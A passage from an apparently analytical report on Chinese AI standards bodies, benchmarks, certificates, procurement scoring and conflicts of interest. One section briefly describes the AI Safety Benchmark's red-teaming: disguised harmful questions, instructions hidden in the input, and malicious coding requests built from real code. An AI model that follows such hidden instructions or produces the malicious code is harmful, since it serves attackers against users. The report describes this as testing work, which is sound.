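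CAICT's August 2026 series also covers much of the same ground as GB/T 45288.3, which grades the maturity of large-model platforms, customisation and inference services. The two could still be complementary, because the national standard grades a provider's services while CAICT's series sets technical requirements. China's Standardization Law supports this kind of split, since it provides for sector standards where no voluntary national standard exists. In practice, a committee can usually define its subject narrowly enough that no national standard covers it.

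Other organisations are already building on CESI's series. T/ISC 0079-2025, an Internet Society of China standard for large models in government, cites Parts 1 and 3 among the documents it depends on. This gives CESI an advantage if buyers eventually want a single way to describe a model or its provider.

The overlap in safety is easier to explain as a division of labour. TC260 writes requirements for public services that the internet regulator oversees, while the risk standard CAICT led covers how companies organise their own risk management. But TC260 and MIIT/TC1 both include the safety of data, models and applications in their plans, so the division could become less clear as MIIT/TC1 moves on to testing models.

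Division of labour describes TC260's position fairly well, while competition better describes SC42 and MIIT/TC1. That competition is limited because CESI and CAICT answer to the same ministry, which can stop a project or merge two of them. Conflicting requirements for the same product would be the best evidence of real rivalry, but there is no clear case so far. A more likely problem for companies is having to prove much the same thing twice.

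## How a standard becomes a test, a purchasing criterion or proof of compliance

When a company says that its AI product "meets the standard", it may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it means | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity with a standard | The product or company meets the requirements of a published text | The company, a customer or an outside assessor |
| A benchmark score | The model did this well on a particular set of tasks | Whoever runs the test |
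| A certificate | An institute vouches that the product met its criteria | The institute |
| Legal compliance | The company has done what the law requires | The regulator |

A chatbot can get the highest score on a benchmark and still be illegal to launch because its maker hasn't filed it with the regulator. A laboratory can certify a product against criteria that no standards body has published. Some standards, such as GB/T 45288.2 on large models, describe how to test but don't set a pass mark, so a model can be tested exactly as the standard describes and still do badly.

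### The embodied intelligence benchmark

The clearest case of a CAICT draft becoming a test is a robotics standard, YD/T 6770-2026, which CAICT drafted with more than 40 other organisations. MIIT released it in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. CGTN (2026) describes it as China's first industry standard for embodied AI.

The standard covers how to set up a test environment, build a library of tasks, run the test and calculate the results. According to CCTV (2026), a tester can use static simulation, dynamic simulation, a real environment or a combination. The tests cover basic abilities, reasoning, and whether a system can complete a task from start to finish. While writing the standard, the drafters built a library of more than 10,000 test tasks of 300 types from factories, homes, shops and logistics.

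By the end of December 2025, before the standard was published, CAICT's AI institute had organised a first round of tests under the "trustworthy AI" label, based on the finished draft. The round covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body, and six companies completed it. This is evidence that the test works in practice, but SESEC doesn't name the companies or give their scores, so the round doesn't show how good the robots are.

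The draft also led to a project in ITU's Study Group 21. ITU's *Output* (2025) is an October draft of a framework for benchmarking embodied AI. ITU's *Proposed updates for Consent* (2026) put forward a later version in June for "consent", the step that opens final approval. Both documents very probably belong to the project SESEC describes, because the subject and study group match.

A CAICT expert told People's Daily (2026) that the standard would help users choose products and stop bad robots from driving out good ones. Both depend on buyers asking for test results, which the standard can't require.

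### Two benchmarks for large models

CAICT's main benchmark for large models is Fangsheng (方升), now in version 3.0. It consists of test methods, data sets, software and a list of abilities to measure, and it now also covers agents and embodied AI.

Leading language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, were 30% better overall in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to CAICT's industry report. Chinese models were about level with foreign ones on basic abilities but clearly behind on reasoning. Models of all kinds were improving fast at planning, from a low level, but were still weak at learning independently. These results are a year old, which is a long time for this kind of test.

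CAICT derived its published ITU benchmark standard from the Fangsheng testing system, so the test came before the standard. The matching Chinese sector standard was still a numbered project in January 2026. By then SAMR had published GB/T 45288.2, the CESI-led national standard on the same subject, but CAICT doesn't present Fangsheng as an application of it. Another laboratory would need CAICT's test questions as well as the standard to reproduce a Fangsheng score.

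CAICT built the AI Safety Benchmark through AIIA with more than 30 companies, universities and research institutes. The benchmark has over a million test items, which originally covered three areas: legal and political "red lines", social ethics and data security. Testers ask harmful questions both directly and in disguise, for example by hiding instructions in the input. Version 2.0 covers five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

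One part tests models that write code. According to CAICT's safety governance report, the testers create malicious requests from fragments of real open-source code. This set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack.

CAICT has published much more about the benchmark's design than about its results, and neither of CAICT's two January 2026 reports ranks models by safety. The benchmark was also not based on a published Chinese standard at that point.

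CAICT acknowledges that some developers cheat on leaderboards and that the methods for detecting whether a model has trained on the test questions are immature. It also says that AI systems that grade answers have biases, and that many popular tests are too general to show how a model would do in a real job. Even so, CAICT wants benchmarks to help buyers choose products, support regulators and inform industrial policy. Tests would have to be considerably more reliable to support regulation or industrial policy than to track progress.

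### The Autohome certificate

A certificate's value depends on the criteria behind it. CAICT's test laboratory, CTTL, issued a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to Autohome, a Chinese car services platform, for its Cangjie model. CTTL tested the model's general abilities, knowledge of cars, handling of different media, and security and compliance.

CTTL tested Autohome's model using an internal laboratory method it had written itself, FG-Z18-0007-02, rather than a national, sector or association standard. CTTL reports that the model "performed well" but gives no scores or pass marks. The certificate alone shows a customer that the model satisfied CTTL, but not how many mistakes it made or whether a rival would have done better.

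There was a reasonable case for writing a new method, since general benchmarks don't cover what car buyers ask about. But in the same announcement, CTTL invited more car services companies to help write specialised standards. If they accept, some of them may later apply for certificates under criteria they helped write.

### When buyers award points

CAICT evaluations do sometimes count in public purchasing. In 2026 the Minhang District Government Procurement Center in Shanghai invited bids for a platform on which district departments could run large models. Bids were scored out of 100, and two of CAICT's evaluations were worth two points each:

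- one of model development, from a series on large pre-trained models
- one of product capability, from a series on generative AI

A bidder earned the points only if its model-management software had reached level 4 or higher and the bidder supplied the certificates. The certificates added to a bidder's score but were not required to bid, so a bidder with neither could still win.

The two certificates were worth four points in total, and price was worth only ten. Under the tender's formula, the cheapest bidder received all ten points for price, and a bidder charging two-thirds more received six. Other things being equal, the two certificates could therefore make up for a price two-thirds higher.

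The tender lists CAICT's evaluation methods by title but gives no standard numbers. A vendor earns the points by passing CAICT's evaluation and couldn't get them just by declaring that it conforms to a published standard.

Putuo, another Shanghai district, wanted a similar platform. The technical requirements in its tender don't mention CAICT. They call for third-party tests of the software, its security and its cryptography, and for a trial run of at least two months before final acceptance.

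The Minhang tender shows that a CAICT certificate can help a vendor win a public contract, but one tender is weak evidence of how common this is.

National guidance gives more weight to filing with the internet regulator than to CAICT's evaluations. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the state planning commission, are for government departments. For general uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should choose only market-tested models that the developer has filed with the regulator. The guidelines also call for thorough testing before launch, but they name no CAICT evaluation, certificate or standard.

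Two other parts of the guidelines could still affect CAICT. The regulator wants national standards for large models in government, including methods for evaluating their performance, and someone will have to write those standards and test models against them. It also wants governments at county level and below to share the models of higher-level governments instead of building their own. This would mean fewer and larger purchases, so a scoring rule like Minhang's would matter much more if a whole province adopted it.

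CESI may be further along in turning a voluntary standard into something customers expect. Under GB/T 46347-2025, a national standard from October 2025, an assessor grades an organisation's management of AI risk from "initial" to "optimization". The grade is based on six abilities, such as assessing, treating and monitoring risks. CESI has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry.

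SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns European companies that Chinese state-affiliated and large private customers may soon ask for such assessments. SESEC regards this as an established Chinese pattern, in which voluntary standards become conditions for market entry. This is plausible because a large customer can require a voluntary standard in its contracts without any change in the law. But this is a forecast, and SESEC cites no contract that already requires the grade. The standard also largely overlaps with CAICT's own risk management standard, YD/T 7173-2026.

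Liu Zhiyuan, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系* (2026) that buyers should choose products and accept projects based on results in real use, rather than leaderboards, vendor demonstrations and figures on paper. A general leaderboard doesn't measure whether a model understands the local dialect at a township clinic, for example. Liu also wants buyers to evaluate the whole system, because a working product includes an organisation's data, rules, tools and human checks as well as the model.

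Putuo's two-month trial is closer to this idea than Minhang's points for certificates. But buyers have to choose a product before they can see it work in their own offices. For high-risk fields, Liu proposes a controlled trial that a product must pass before it enters use, followed by monitoring. Liu also proposes confidential, regularly changed banks of real tasks for each industry, built with help from its leading companies. That would make cheating harder, but the companies being tested would still help write the test.

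### Filing a public AI service

Before launching a public chatbot that could shape public opinion, a company must by law assess the service's safety and file it with the internet regulator, which keeps the record. A tool that only a company's own staff can use falls outside the definition of a generative AI service in GB/T 45654, the basic safety standard.

That standard is the main criterion for the assessment, and an appendix gives assessment methods. SAMR addresses it to service providers, but regulators and "third-party evaluation institutions" can also use it as a reference. So a provider can presumably do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, while the regulator decides whether to accept the filing.

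SAMR names no assessor in the scope of GB/T 45654, and there is no clear evidence that a CAICT certificate has any special legal weight in filing. CAICT could be useful as an outside assessor, or its tests could help a company find problems early. But a certificate for good performance, such as Autohome's, wouldn't address the standard's requirements unless the tests covered the same risks.

Another institute may develop a test better suited to filing. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is also under MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considers current frameworks inadequate and wants a standardised testing platform to support compliance. The centre plans to combine automated attacks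 and stress tests with human oversight.

This benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654. The centre, unlike CAICT, is a named drafter of that standard, so the benchmark probably uses the standard's list. If so, companies preparing to file would have a reason to prefer its test to the AI Safety Benchmark. The regulator would still have to decide whether to accept the results as evidence.

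### The conflict-of-interest objection

CAICT helps write standards, tests products against them and issues certificates to companies that may have helped draft them. Such a company could steer a standard towards what its product already does well, and then gain an advantage over its rivals in tenders that award points for meeting it. CAICT has a reason to keep its industry partners happy, because it needs them for future standards and tests.

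Wei Kai is secretary-general of MIIT/TC1 and also directs CAICT's AI institute, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). He therefore helps run both the committee behind the embodied intelligence standard and the institute that ran the first tests based on it. In August 2026 the institute, the testing laboratory and a humanoid robot company jointly published *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a report on training grounds for robots.

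None of this proves that CAICT has favoured anyone, and there is no clear public case of a co-drafter getting an undeserved result. CAICT also doesn't control a sector standard alone, because a working group reviews the draft and the ministry approves it. The embodied intelligence standard had more than 40 drafting organisations, and competitors among them would have had good reason to object to a text that favoured one company.

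These checks apply to the text of a standard, though, not to each test or certificate, so they wouldn't catch a laboratory that graded a partner generously. They also don't apply to internal methods like the one CTTL used for Autohome. The ministry isn't a fully independent check, because CAICT is the ministry's own institute.

The best defence of these overlapping roles is that expertise is scarce. Most of the people who know how robots fail are those who build them, and a standard written without them would probably be worse. This is a good reason to let companies help with drafting, but a weaker one for having the same institute run the committee's office, the tests and the certification.

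CAICT could reduce the problem without giving up any of these roles. It could state on each certificate whether the company helped write the criteria, and publish the scores along with the pass mark. It can't publish all its test questions, because developers would train their models on them, but it could let a second laboratory repeat some of the tests confidentially. The centre building the July 2026 benchmark could do this, although it answers to the same ministry.
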